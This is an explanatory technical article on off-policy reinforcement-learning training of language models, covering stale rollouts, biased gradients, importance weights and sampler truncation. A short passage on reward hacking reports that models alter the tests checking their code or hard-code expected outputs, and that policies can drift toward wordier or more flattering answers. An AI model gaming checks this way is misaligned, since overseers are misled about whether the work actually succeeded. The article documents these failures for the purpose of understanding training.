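# Off-policy training of language models: biased gradients, exploding importance weights and reward hacking

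## Training on data from an older policy

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers to prompts, a scoring procedure grades them, and an optimiser changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers use it after a model has learnt to predict text, to improve its mathematics, programming, tool use and behaviour as a chat assistant. In the textbook version, the model learns only from answers it has just written. In practice, the answers often come from a version of the model that is several updates old, or from the same version running on slightly different software. Training on these answers is called off-policy training. It saves a lot of time but violates an assumption behind the mathematics of the update.

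*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a loop of generation, assessment and training. During generation, the model writes one or more complete answers to each prompt in a batch. During assessment, each answer is given a numerical reward. The reward can come from an automatic verifier, such as a program that compares the final answer with the known one or runs tests on code. It can also come from a reward model, which is a second network trained to predict human preferences, or from another language model acting as a judge. A complete answer together with its reward is called a rollout. Training then adjusts the model's weights, and the loop starts again with the adjusted model.

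### The REINFORCE update

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Reinforcement learning treats this rule for choosing tokens as a policy, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its $T$ tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

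$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\cdot\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,y_1)\cdots\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{T-1})$$

Training aims to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)$, which is the average reward over everything the model might write. Nobody can sum over all possible answers. But since $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, the gradient of that sum is itself an average over answers that the model samples, and a modest batch of rollouts gives an estimate of it. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the full derivation. It leads to REINFORCE, the algorithm that Williams published in 1992 and from which most of today's methods descend:

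$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $A$ is the advantage, the amount by which a rollout scored better than a baseline. The optimiser takes a small step in the direction of this gradient. The step raises the log-probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative advantage, with each rollout weighted in proportion to the size of its advantage.

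A model writes four solutions to a school maths problem, and an answer checker gives a reward of 1 to the one correct solution and 0 to the others. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.25 as a baseline gives the correct solution an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.25. Every token of the correct solution becomes a little more likely, including any that contributed nothing to the result, because the checker scores only the solution as a whole. Without a baseline, the three wrong solutions would contribute nothing and the gradient estimate would be noisier. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the sampled answer leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all answers sum to one whatever the model's weights are. The group mean includes each solution's own reward, which with four solutions shrinks the average gradient to three quarters of its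 size but does not change its direction.

The subscript $y\sim\pi_\theta$ means that the average runs over answers drawn from the current policy, the version of the model that the optimiser is about to change. The behaviour policy, $\mu$, is the version of the model, together with its sampling software, that produced the rollouts. The batch average is an unbiased estimate of the gradient when $\mu$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the same, but one update is enough to make them differ.

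### Where off-policy data comes from

Many developers generate a large batch of responses at once because it is efficient, then split it into mini-batches and update the model on each in turn. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) describes this as common practice. Its experiments used mini-batches of 1,024 responses and large batches of 2,048 to 8,192, which gives two, four or eight updates per large batch. The first update is on-policy, but by the eighth the model has been updated seven times since it generated the data. Other developers pass over the same rollouts repeatedly, which also means training on data from an older policy. Lambert says one to four gradient steps per batch is usual, though the DAPO method takes 16. The developers of Tülu 3 took four for their smaller models but only one for the 405-billion-parameter model, to keep training stable.

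In an asynchronous system, one group of processors generates rollouts while another updates the weights, and neither waits for the other. By the time a rollout reaches the trainer, the weights have usually changed. This lag can add to the one caused by splitting a batch across several updates. In the training of *Limite 1B* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model, the trainer made between 7 and 19 updates per behaviour policy while the next set of rollouts was still being generated.

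Replay goes further and stores old rollouts for reuse. *RLEP* (2025) traces the idea in reinforcement learning to Lin in 1992, but it is still uncommon with language models. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), most methods use fresh rollouts for a few steps and then discard them, because a language model can produce new ones with relatively little effort, whereas a robot has to collect them in the physical world. That reasoning suits short answers better than rollouts that run for hours. Replay can also fail badly. When *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) reran an original training algorithm on that algorithm's archived rollouts, training usually collapsed. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) therefore deletes stored rollouts above a maximum age and keeps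 fresh ones in every batch. The behaviour policy can even be further along in training than the current one. In *RLEP*, a new run starts from scratch and learns from the stored rollouts of a model that has finished training.

Even a system that avoids all of this is slightly off-policy, because the sampling and training software can assign different probabilities to the same token when they use the same weights. This difference is called engine mismatch.

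### A timeline of three updates

In the simplest asynchronous system, generating a batch and training on a batch each take one period, and the sampler loads the newest finished weights at the start of each period. The weights start at $\theta_0$.

| Period | Sampler | Trainer | Staleness of the batch in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | writes batch A with $\theta_0$ | waits | – |
| 2 | writes batch B with $\theta_0$ | learns from A, $\theta_0\to\theta_1$ | 0 |
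| 3 | writes batch C with $\theta_1$ | learns from B, $\theta_1\to\theta_2$ | 1 |
| 4 | writes batch D with $\theta_2$ | learns from C, $\theta_2\to\theta_3$ | 1 |

Staleness is the number of updates by which the behaviour policy lags behind the current policy. Batch B comes from $\theta_0$, but the trainer has already reached $\theta_1$ when it starts training on it, and every later batch is also one update behind. In exchange, three updates take four periods, while a synchronous system, which alternates between generating text and training, would need six. The real saving is smaller because each task runs more slowly on half of the cluster than it would on the whole.

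A rollout much longer than the rest might begin in period 2 and finish at the end of period 4. Many systems do not restart such a rollout when new weights arrive. In *Li²SAO* (2026), the sampler pauses an unfinished rollout, loads the latest weights and continues from the existing text. In this example, $\theta_0$ generates the beginning, $\theta_1$ the middle and $\theta_2$ the end. When the trainer uses the rollout in period 5, holding $\theta_3$, those parts are three, two and one updates old. Because no single version generated the whole rollout, $\mu$ has to denote, for each token, the version that sampled it. This can happen even without separate machines for sampling and training. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) used one pool of processors for both jobs in turn, and its unfinished rollouts also carried over into the next version.

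A rollout also grows staler after its last token is generated, while it waits in the pool for the trainer. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates this staleness from the kind that builds up during generation. Long answers grow stale mainly during generation, and a trainer that falls behind its samplers adds to the staleness from waiting.

### Why developers accept stale data

Generation is slow, and response lengths vary widely. *Part II* (Lu, Liu et al., 2025), a report on Alibaba's ROLL Flash training system, cites measurements in which rollouts take over 70% of training time and the longest responses are more than 20 times the median length. Extra processors do little to speed up one very long response, because the model must generate its tokens one after another. In a synchronous system, most of the hardware therefore sits idle until the last rollout is done.

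Lu and colleagues also derive bounds that show what staleness buys. Let $K$ processors handle $N$ rollouts per update, with average generation time $g$ and average training time $s$ per rollout, and let $L$ be the longest possible generation time. If the trainer uses each rollout once, the time per update is at most

$$T_{\text{sync}}\le\frac{N}{K}(g+s)+L,\qquad T_{\text{async}}\le\frac{N}{K}(g+s)+\frac{L}{\alpha+1}$$

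where $\alpha$ is the number of updates by which the sampler may lag, and the asynchronous system divides its processors in the best proportion. The ordinary work is the same on both sides. Only the wait for the longest rollout shrinks: by half with a permitted lag of one, to a sixth with a lag of five. Most of the benefit therefore comes early, which agrees with their finding that a small permitted lag often gives close to the maximum speed. In their experiments asynchronous training was up to 2.24 times as fast as synchronous training on tasks with verifiable answers, and up to 2.72 times on tasks in which the model acts over many steps.

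*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence for language models. It compared synchronous runs with asynchronous runs whose data lagged by one update, and both reached about the same final quality. The reported speed gain was about 25% for a 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts, about 40% for an 8-billion-parameter chatbot and 68% for a small model on grade-school maths. The last two figures are measured differently. The chatbot's compute time fell from 230 to 142, and the paper reports the time saved, 38%. On maths it fell from 218 to 129 minutes, and the paper reports the gain in rate. Measured as time saved, the maths figure is 41%, close to the chatbot's. Part of the 25% gain in summarisation came from the software, because the synchronous run wrote its answers with a training library that is much slower at generation than the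 dedicated one in the asynchronous run. The chatbot comparison is cleaner because both runs used the fast library, and the gain there came from no longer leaving processors idle.

Answers in the chatbot experiment ran to at most 1,024 tokens. Models that now write code and operate a terminal produce much longer rollouts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a four-week run on about 10,500 processors that produced over 100 million rollouts. The median rollout took about 12 minutes, and roughly 2% took longer than an hour. In about one training step out of five, at least one contributing rollout had taken more than six hours. Because waiting for every rollout was impractical, Reflection refreshed the sampler's weights after each update, let unfinished rollouts continue, and recorded which policy version produced each token. On average, the sampled tokens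 were five policy versions behind the trainer. Other projects set different limits on this lag. *Motif 3* (2026) limited rollouts to an age of one step, while *INTELLECT-3* (2025) allowed up to eight.

### Distance between policies, and the reward itself

Staleness counts updates and leaves open how far each one moved the model. Five tiny steps may change less than one large one, which is why *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) keeps the age of a behaviour policy apart from its drift. The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which compares two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes:

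$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere, and it grows as $P$ gives more probability to outcomes that are unlikely under $Q$. If $P$ gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and $Q$ gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives about 0.51, so the order matters. In the Beam run, the median divergence between the sampling and training policies was 0.00022 nats per token. Just after a restart, before any data had become stale, it was 0.000087, or roughly two fifths of the median. Researchers also measure the policy's divergence from the model as it was before reinforcement learning began, and often penalise it to keep the policy close to that model.

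Training maximises a proxy reward, which is rarely the same as the true reward, the thing that the designers want. Noukhovitch and colleagues deliberately built this gap into their summarisation experiment. For the proxy reward, they used the score from a small reward model, which they had trained on the judgements of a larger one with 6.7 billion parameters. They trained the policy against the smaller model and used the larger model's score as the true reward, to check whether the summaries had improved.

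Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward through behaviour that does not serve the true reward. The Beam report lists typical cases from programming tasks, in which a model alters the tests that check its work or hard-codes the expected outputs. The tests then pass even though the program does not do what the task required.

Over-optimisation is the stage at which further gains in proxy reward lower the true reward. It can happen without any identifiable trick, as when a policy becomes slightly wordier or more flattering with each update. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues observed its onset. They divided a set of human preferences in half, fitted a reward model to each half and trained a policy against one of the two models. Scores from both models rose until around 150,000 training samples, when gains on the model used for training stopped carrying over to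 the other. Past such a point, the training score can keep rising while quality falls.

Off-policy training raises three problems. Averaging a batch of rollouts from $\mu$ as if they came from $\pi$ gives a biased gradient. The standard correction multiplies each rollout's contribution by its importance weight, the product over all its tokens of the probability under $\pi$ divided by the probability under $\mu$. As *P1-VL* (2026) points out, this product can grow exponentially with the length of the rollout, so a few rollouts can outweigh the rest. Off-policy updates may also make reward hacking worse, though this claim, unlike the other two, is contested.

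## Why old data gives a biased gradient

The REINFORCE estimate has the right average only when the current policy wrote the rollouts. The reason lies in one step of its derivation. In the expected reward $J(\theta)$, only the probabilities of the answers depend on the model's weights, so

$$\nabla J=\sum_y R\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

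The trainer never multiplies by the factor $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ in the middle sum. That factor enters through sampling, because answers that the policy favours turn up more often in the batch. When the behaviour policy $\mu$ writes the batch, answers turn up at $\mu$'s frequencies, and the same computation averages to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y \mu(y\mid x)\,R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

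The gradient bias is the difference between the two averages. A larger batch does not reduce it, because more rollouts only estimate the wrong average more precisely.

The second average is the gradient of a different objective, $\sum_y\mu(y\mid x)\,R\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Increasing this objective trains the model to imitate the old answers, each in proportion to its reward. Imitating well-rewarded answers often helps, but a step that increases this objective can lower the current policy's expected reward.

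### Two actions

Suppose a model writes a single token, A or B, and one number (a logit) controls its choice. The current policy $\pi$ picks A with probability 0.8, and the older policy $\mu$ picked it with probability 0.5. A earns a reward of 1.5 and B earns 0.5, so the model should move towards A. When the logit rises slightly, $\log\pi(A)$ rises at a rate of 0.2 and $\log\pi(B)$ falls at a rate of 0.8. Each action's contribution to the average gradient is its frequency in the data, times its reward or advantage, times the rate at which its log-probability changes.

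| Data and method | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| From π, no baseline | 0.8 × 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.24 | 0.2 × 0.5 × (−0.8) = −0.08 | 0.16 |
| From π, baseline 1.0 | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.2 × (−0.5) × (−0.8) = 0.08 | 0.16 |
| From μ, no baseline | 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.8) = −0.20 | −0.05 |
| From μ, baseline 1.0 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05 | 0.5 × (−0.5) × (−0.8) = 0.20 | 0.25 |
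| From μ, weights 1.6 and 0.4 | 0.5 × 1.6 × 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.24 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × (−0.8) = −0.08 | 0.16 |

The true gradient is 0.16, but without a correction the old data give −0.05, so the update makes A, the better action, less likely. B's reward is positive, so every sample of B pushes the model towards B, and the push is strong because the current policy rarely picks B. B's rarity offsets the strength of each push in fresh data, but not in the old data, which contain B two and a half times as often as $\pi$ would produce it. If training continued on these data, the policy would settle at a probability of 0.75 for A, where it would imitate the old answers in proportion to their rewards, although the expected reward is highest at a probability of 1.

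The importance weights in the last row correct the average. A's weight is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and B's is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so A and B count in proportion to how often $\pi$ would have chosen them.

Subtracting a baseline $b$ from every reward can change the average gradient substantially when the data is old, though it has no effect on that average when the data is fresh. The subtraction adds $-b$ times the average of $\nabla\log\pi$, which is zero under $\pi$. Under $\mu$ that average is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.3, so the uncorrected gradient becomes −0.05 + 0.3$b$. A baseline of 0.7 happens to give the correct gradient of 0.16, but a baseline of 1.0 overshoots to 0.25. A trainer that used the mean reward of a large group of old rollouts would subtract roughly 1.0, because that is the mean reward under $\mu$. With importance weights, the baseline again leaves the average gradient unchanged.

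Although 0.25 is biased, it has the right sign, and with two actions, subtracting the mean of the old rewards always gives the right sign. With three actions, it may not lead to the best one. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows this for a policy with a separate logit for each action. On average, the update then changes each logit in proportion to the action's frequency in the old data times its reward minus the mean, whatever the current policy is. Suppose the rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0, and the old policy chose these actions 5%, 55% and 40% of the time. The mean reward is 0.49. The best action's logit rises at a rate of 0.05 × 0.51 = 0.026, while the second-best action's rises at 0.55 × 0.31 = 0.17. Long training on such data therefore produces a policy that almost always picks the second-best action, because the old policy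 picked it so often.

### Whole answers and single tokens

The same correction works for a complete answer. The importance ratio of token $t$ is $\rho_t=\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})/\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$, where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. Weighting each rollout by the product of its ratios gives the exact gradient:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_T\;A(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

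This holds as long as $\mu$ could have written every answer that $\pi$ can write, since weighting cannot correct for an answer that never appears. It also holds for a model that uses tools. Li (2025) explains in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, a guide to an open-source training library, that the environment's own probabilities, such as the chance that a search returns a certain page, are the same under both policies and cancel. Li also warns that the software must treat the weight as a fixed number when it differentiates the weighted log-probability. Otherwise it adds a term that is not part of the gradient of $J$, which introduces a new bias.

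The full product varies wildly for long answers, so most trainers correct each token by its own ratio instead:

$$g_{\text{tok}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t\,A(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm that uses the group's mean reward as its baseline, weights each token by only that token's importance ratio. The exact formula also includes the ratios of the tokens before and after it, which GRPO drops.

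The ratios of the earlier tokens correct for how often the model reaches a given prefix, meaning the prompt and the text so far. Adding a second token, C or D, to the example shows the effect of omitting these ratios. The first token is still A with probability 0.8 under $\pi$ and 0.5 under $\mu$. Both policies choose C half the time regardless of the first token, and one logit controls that choice. The reward is 1 for AC, 2 for BD and 0 for the other two answers. The current policy usually starts with A, after which C is the better continuation, so the true gradient for the second token's logit is 0.5 × (0.4 × 1 − 0.1 × 2) = 0.10, which favours C. In the old data, A and B are equally common, so the average gradient is 0.5 × (0.25 × 1 − 0.25 × 2) = −0.125, which favours D. The second token's own ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1, so the token-level correction doesn't change this. Also multiplying by the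 first token's ratio, which is 1.6 after A and 0.4 after B, restores the true gradient of 0.10.

The ratios of the later tokens correct for how the answer continues. A rollout's reward depends on what the old policy wrote after a token, so the advantage measures how well the old policy would do from there. Suppose that the old model solved a problem 20% of the time after starting a proof by induction and 40% of the time after starting by contradiction. It has since learnt to finish inductions and would now succeed 70% of the time with them. Without the later ratios, an update on the old rewards still discourages induction, even though it is now the better opening. The blog post *Sequence-level vs. Token-level Importance Sampling in RL for LLMs* explains that old data underestimate the value of a prefix where the policy has since improved and overestimate it where the policy has got worse.

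Treating the whole answer as one action avoids both errors, because the prompt is then the only prefix and the reward is for a finished text. The blog post's author at first found this view more convincing but later came to prefer the token-level view, which gives a biased but more stable gradient.

### A first-order approximation

The token-level correction has a justification when the two policies are close. The Qwen team at Alibaba sets it out in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*. The expected reward of the current policy, written as an average over old data, is $\mathbb{E}_\mu[\rho_1\cdots\rho_T\,R]$. If every ratio is close to 1, the product is close to a sum:

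$$\rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_T\approx 1+\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\rho_t-1)$$

Replacing the product with the sum and differentiating gives the token-level gradient. The approximation keeps the terms that contain one deviation $\rho_t-1$ and drops those that multiply two or more. The token-level gradient equals the true gradient when $\pi = \mu$. As $\pi$ and $\mu$ move apart, the gradient bias at first grows in proportion to the distance between them.

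The longer the answer, the closer the ratios must be to 1. If every ratio is 1.001, the product over 100 tokens is 1.105 and the sum approximation gives 1.100. Over 4,096 tokens, the product is about 60 and the approximation gives 5.1. This is a harsh case, because real answers contain ratios on both sides of 1, which partly cancel, but negligible differences per token can still compound into a significant difference over the whole answer.

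The Qwen team splits each ratio into two factors, and the approximation needs both to stay near 1:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\mu_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t)}=\frac{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t)}{\mu_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t)}\times\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t)}$$

Here $\mu_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ is the model with its old weights run in the sampling software, and $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ is the same model run in the training software. The left factor measures engine mismatch, and the right one measures how far the updates have moved the model since it wrote the answer. Smaller or fewer updates per batch keep the right factor near 1 but do not change the left one. On this account, the token's ratio is part of the approximation, so omitting it loses the first-order match for any data not sampled from $\pi$.

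### Bias and the square of the length

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) investigated sudden collapses in the training of a tool-using model at ByteDance. In a follow-up post, Li and Liu (2025) gave an upper bound of order $T^2\Delta_{\max}$ on the bias of the token-level gradient, where $T$ is the answer's length in tokens and $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest divergence between the two policies at any single token. Doubling the answer length therefore quadruples the bound if $\Delta_{\max}$ stays the same.

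A simple count gives the same quadratic growth in $T$, which is a useful check because the investigation's original page now refers readers to a revised version with several corrected derivations. Divergence here means total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of next tokens, which is 0.3 in the two-action example. By position $t$, the policies have had $t-1$ chances to diverge, so the chance of reaching a given set of prefixes differs by at most $(t-1)\Delta_{\max}$. Another $T-t$ tokens follow position $t$, so with rewards between 0 and 1 the expected reward of the continuation differs by at most $(T-t)\Delta_{\max}$. The two errors add up to at most $(T-1)\Delta_{\max}$ for each token. The gradient is a sum over $T$ tokens, so the total error is at most $T(T-1)\Delta_{\max}$, times a constant that depends on how large one token's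 gradient can be.

This limit is a worst case, reached only if the policies differ by the maximum at every position and all the errors push in the same direction. In practice, most tokens are nearly certain under both policies, and errors at different positions can cancel. Still, the limit shows why a level of drift that was harmless for answers of a few hundred tokens may be too much for answers of many thousands.

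### Earlier theory of off-policy gradients

Long before language models, researchers met the problem of prefixes as a more general problem with states, the situations in which an agent has to act. Degris and colleagues introduced OffPAC (Off-Policy Actor-Critic) in 2012 with a theorem that seemed to extend the policy gradient to old data, as Imani, Graves and White (2018) recount in *An Off-policy Policy Gradient Theorem Using Emphatic Weightings*. The algorithm uses a ratio to correct for the choice of action in each state, but it does not correct for how often the behaviour policy visited each state. Degris and colleagues later published an erratum saying that the proof holds only for a tabular policy, which stores separate parameters for each state. The theorem therefore does not cover neural networks, which share parameters across states.

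Imani and colleagues proved a version that does. Their objective $J_\mu$ is the expected reward from a chosen set of starting states, and its gradient is

$$\nabla J_\mu=\sum_s m(s)\sum_a \nabla\pi(a\mid s)\,q_\pi(s,a)$$

where $q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected future reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. The emphatic weighting $m(s)$ counts how much a state matters as a starting point, plus how often $\pi$ would arrive there from other starting points. OffPAC uses only the behaviour policy's frequency of visits.

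Imani and colleagues demonstrated the bias in a world with three states. From the start, action A0 leads to one state and action A1 to another. The policy cannot tell these two states apart, so it must use the same action probabilities in both, although their best actions differ. The behaviour policy chose A1 three quarters of the time, so the OffPAC update gave less weight to the state that A0 leads to. The current policy started close to the optimum, with a 90% probability of A0, and the algorithm used exact values instead of estimates. The update still moved the policy away from the optimum. It raised the probability of A1 in the two indistinguishable states, which made A0 less valuable at the start, and the policy gradually switched to A1 everywhere. With the emphatic weighting, the policy converged to the optimum.

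For a language model, each prefix is a state and the prompt is the only starting point. If later rewards are not discounted, the formula that Imani and colleagues use to estimate the weighting reduces to the product of the ratios of all earlier tokens. The token-level gradient omits this product, so applying the theorem brings back the long products that token-level methods were meant to avoid. The theorem also requires an estimate of $q_\pi$, the value of each token under the current policy, which GRPO does not have.

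OffPAC and its descendants still often work well. Graves, Imani and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings*, prove that the OffPAC update has the wrong stationary point in the three-state world, but they also explain why such failures may be rare. If the policy is flexible enough to do the best thing in every state at once, it doesn't have to trade one state off against another, so the weighting of states doesn't change the solution. A large language model can distinguish most prefixes, which suggests that the bias affects it less than it affected the three-state policy. But prefixes share the model's weights, so during training an update for one prefix still changes the model's predictions for others. The experiments by Graves and colleagues used two classic control tasks and a small image-based world, so they don't show how much this matters for text.

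### When a biased gradient still improves the policy

A biased update can still improve the model. A small enough step raises the expected reward whenever the average update and the true gradient point less than 90 degrees apart, which is guaranteed if the bias is smaller in magnitude than the true gradient. In the two-action example, the true gradient is 0.16. Old data with a baseline give a bias of 0.09, so the step raises the expected reward. Removing the baseline changes the bias to −0.21, which reverses the update and lowers the expected reward. Bias can become more harmful as training succeeds, because the true gradient approaches zero near an optimum and the bias may not.

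Kakade and Langford turned this idea into a guarantee in 2002. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to language models. It rests on an exact identity:

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{c_t\sim d_t^{\pi},\;y_t\sim\pi}\big[A^\mu(c_t,y_t)\big]$$

Here $c_t$ is a prefix, $d_t^\pi$ is the distribution of prefixes that $\pi$ reaches at position $t$, and $A^\mu$ is the advantage of a token if the old policy finishes the answer. The old policy's advantages give the new policy's true gain if the average runs over the new policy's prefixes. The trainer has only the old policy's prefixes, and averaging over those gives a predicted gain $L$. The true gain is at least $L$ minus the largest possible prediction error, so the new policy must be better than the old one if $L$ exceeds this maximum error.

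For rewards between 0 and 1, the classical limit on the error is $T(T-1)\,D_{\max}$, where $D_{\max}$ is the largest KL divergence at any token. This limit applies to the error in the predicted reward, and the one from Li and Liu applies to the error in the gradient, but both grow with the square of the length. Li and colleagues give an example with 4,096 tokens and a $D_{\max}$ of 0.0001. The limit is then 1,677, although no policy can gain more than 1. To guarantee a gain of even 0.01 at that length, $D_{\max}$ would have to be about $6 \times 10^{-10}$. Even the median divergence in the Beam run was more than 300,000 times as large, and the limit depends on the largest divergence.

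Li and colleagues also derive tighter limits. One grows with $T^{3/2}$ and gives about 35 in the same example, which is still too large to guarantee anything. Another grows only in proportion to the length. Each depends on the token where the policies differ most, so a few tokens with large differences can remove the guarantee for a whole answer. Li and colleagues therefore propose leaving such answers out of the update.

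Despite the lack of a guarantee, some evidence suggests that the bias is harmless over a few updates. Pang and Jin (2025), in *On the Theory and Practice of GRPO*, show that GRPO in effect estimates the gradient at the old policy rather than the current one. Since $\rho_t\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\mu$, the ratio cancels most of the change in the gradient as the model moves away from the old weights. They argue that this does little harm because trainers usually replace the old policy every 4 to 10 updates. To test this, they removed the importance ratios and used only gradients estimated at the old policy, with four updates per batch. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on maths problems did about as well as with standard GRPO, and slightly better towards the end. The experiment used one small model and a single pass through the data, and the old policy was never more than three updates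 behind. It is also a mild test of off-policy training because four gradients taken at the same old policy come close to one larger on-policy step.

Li and Liu consider the bias tolerable when the two policies diverge only because of weight updates and the algorithm limits those updates, for example by clipping, which adds its own bias. Theoretical work on stale data reaches a similar result by bounding the bias in terms of staleness times learning rate. These arguments assume that the two policies would agree if the weights stopped changing. Engine mismatch breaks that assumption because it persists even at a learning rate of zero. Li and Liu therefore consider the token-level bias intolerable when the mismatch is large, and they expect training to collapse more easily.

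## Why importance weights explode

The full importance weight removes the gradient bias, but when responses are thousands of tokens long, it can vary so much between them that a large batch holds less information than one fresh rollout.

### The support condition

Let $W(y)=\rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_T$ be a rollout's importance weight, and let $f(y)$ be the quantity to average, here the advantage times the gradient of the log-probability. Then

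$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[W(y)f(y)]=\sum_{y:\,\mu(y)>0}\mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,f(y)=\sum_{y:\,\mu(y)>0}\pi(y)f(y)$$

The last sum equals the true average under $\pi$ if it covers every answer that $\pi$ can produce. This requires $\mu$ to give each of those answers a positive probability, which is called the support condition. If the sum leaves some answers out, it is still correct only if their contributions add up to zero.

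A language model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability, so two versions of a model always meet the condition if the software samples from their full distributions. Many systems sample from only part of the distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. In both cases, the software scales up the kept probabilities to sum to 1. If the kept tokens had a total probability of 0.95, each one becomes 1/0.95 times as likely, so its importance ratio is 0.95 when the model's weights are the same. As *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out for top-k, this ratio can never exceed 1.

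When the sampler excludes some tokens, the weights no longer average 1. If it keeps 99% of the probability at every step, every 1,000-token answer has a weight of $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. This is also the chance that the current policy $\pi$, sampled without exclusions, would write 1,000 tokens without choosing any that the sampler excludes. Nearly all of $\pi$'s answers of this length therefore contain at least one excluded token, and the training data contain none of those answers.

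Correcting each token by its own ratio does not solve this either. *When All Rollouts Fail* (2026) shows that, at a given prefix, this correction is exact for the tokens the sampler keeps but cannot recover the contribution of those it excludes. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the sampler drops the third. Both kept tokens then have a ratio of 0.9. If every sample has an advantage of 1, the average update should be zero, as it is with fresh data, but the weighted update raises the kept tokens' logits at rates of 0.06 and 0.03 and lowers the dropped token's at a rate of 0.09. An advantage of −1 reverses all three changes.

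In *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) proved the general result that under top-k or top-p sampling, a constant positive advantage concentrates the policy on its most likely tokens and a constant negative one spreads it out. Weighting by the exact token-level importance ratio only multiplies this drift by the total probability of the tokens the sampler keeps. GRPO's advantages sum to zero over a group of rollouts, but the drift remains when the trainer averages over tokens. Longer answers fail more often and contribute more tokens to the average, which makes the average advantage per token negative. In the paper's tests on a two-billion-parameter model, token-level ratios left 98% of the drift.

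They also describe a case in which the problem does not show up in the weights. By default, the sampling engine vLLM returns the probabilities it computed before applying the cut-off. A trainer that uses these probabilities gets a ratio of 1 for every token, so the mismatch goes unnoticed.

The remedy is to change one of the two policies. The trainer can apply the sampler's cut-off to its own probabilities, so that it trains the truncated policy instead of the full one. Wang and colleagues tried this on a nine-billion-parameter model, continuing from a run that had trained without the fix. After ten steps, accuracy on held-out maths problems was 8.8 points higher than without it. With full sampling, the fix made no difference. Developers can also sample without cut-offs, as *Stale but Stable* (2026) did. Lowering the sampling temperature favours likely tokens but excludes none, so the support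 condition still holds and exact ratios correct for the change.

### How the variance grows

When the support condition holds, the weight averages exactly 1 under $\mu$. Its spread depends on the chi-squared divergence between the policies at each token:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu)=\mathbb{E}_\mu[\rho^2]-1$$

Since each ratio averages 1, this divergence is the variance of the ratio. In the earlier example with two actions, the ratios were 1.6 and 0.4 and occurred equally often. Their mean square is 1.36, so the divergence is 1.36 − 1 = 0.36.

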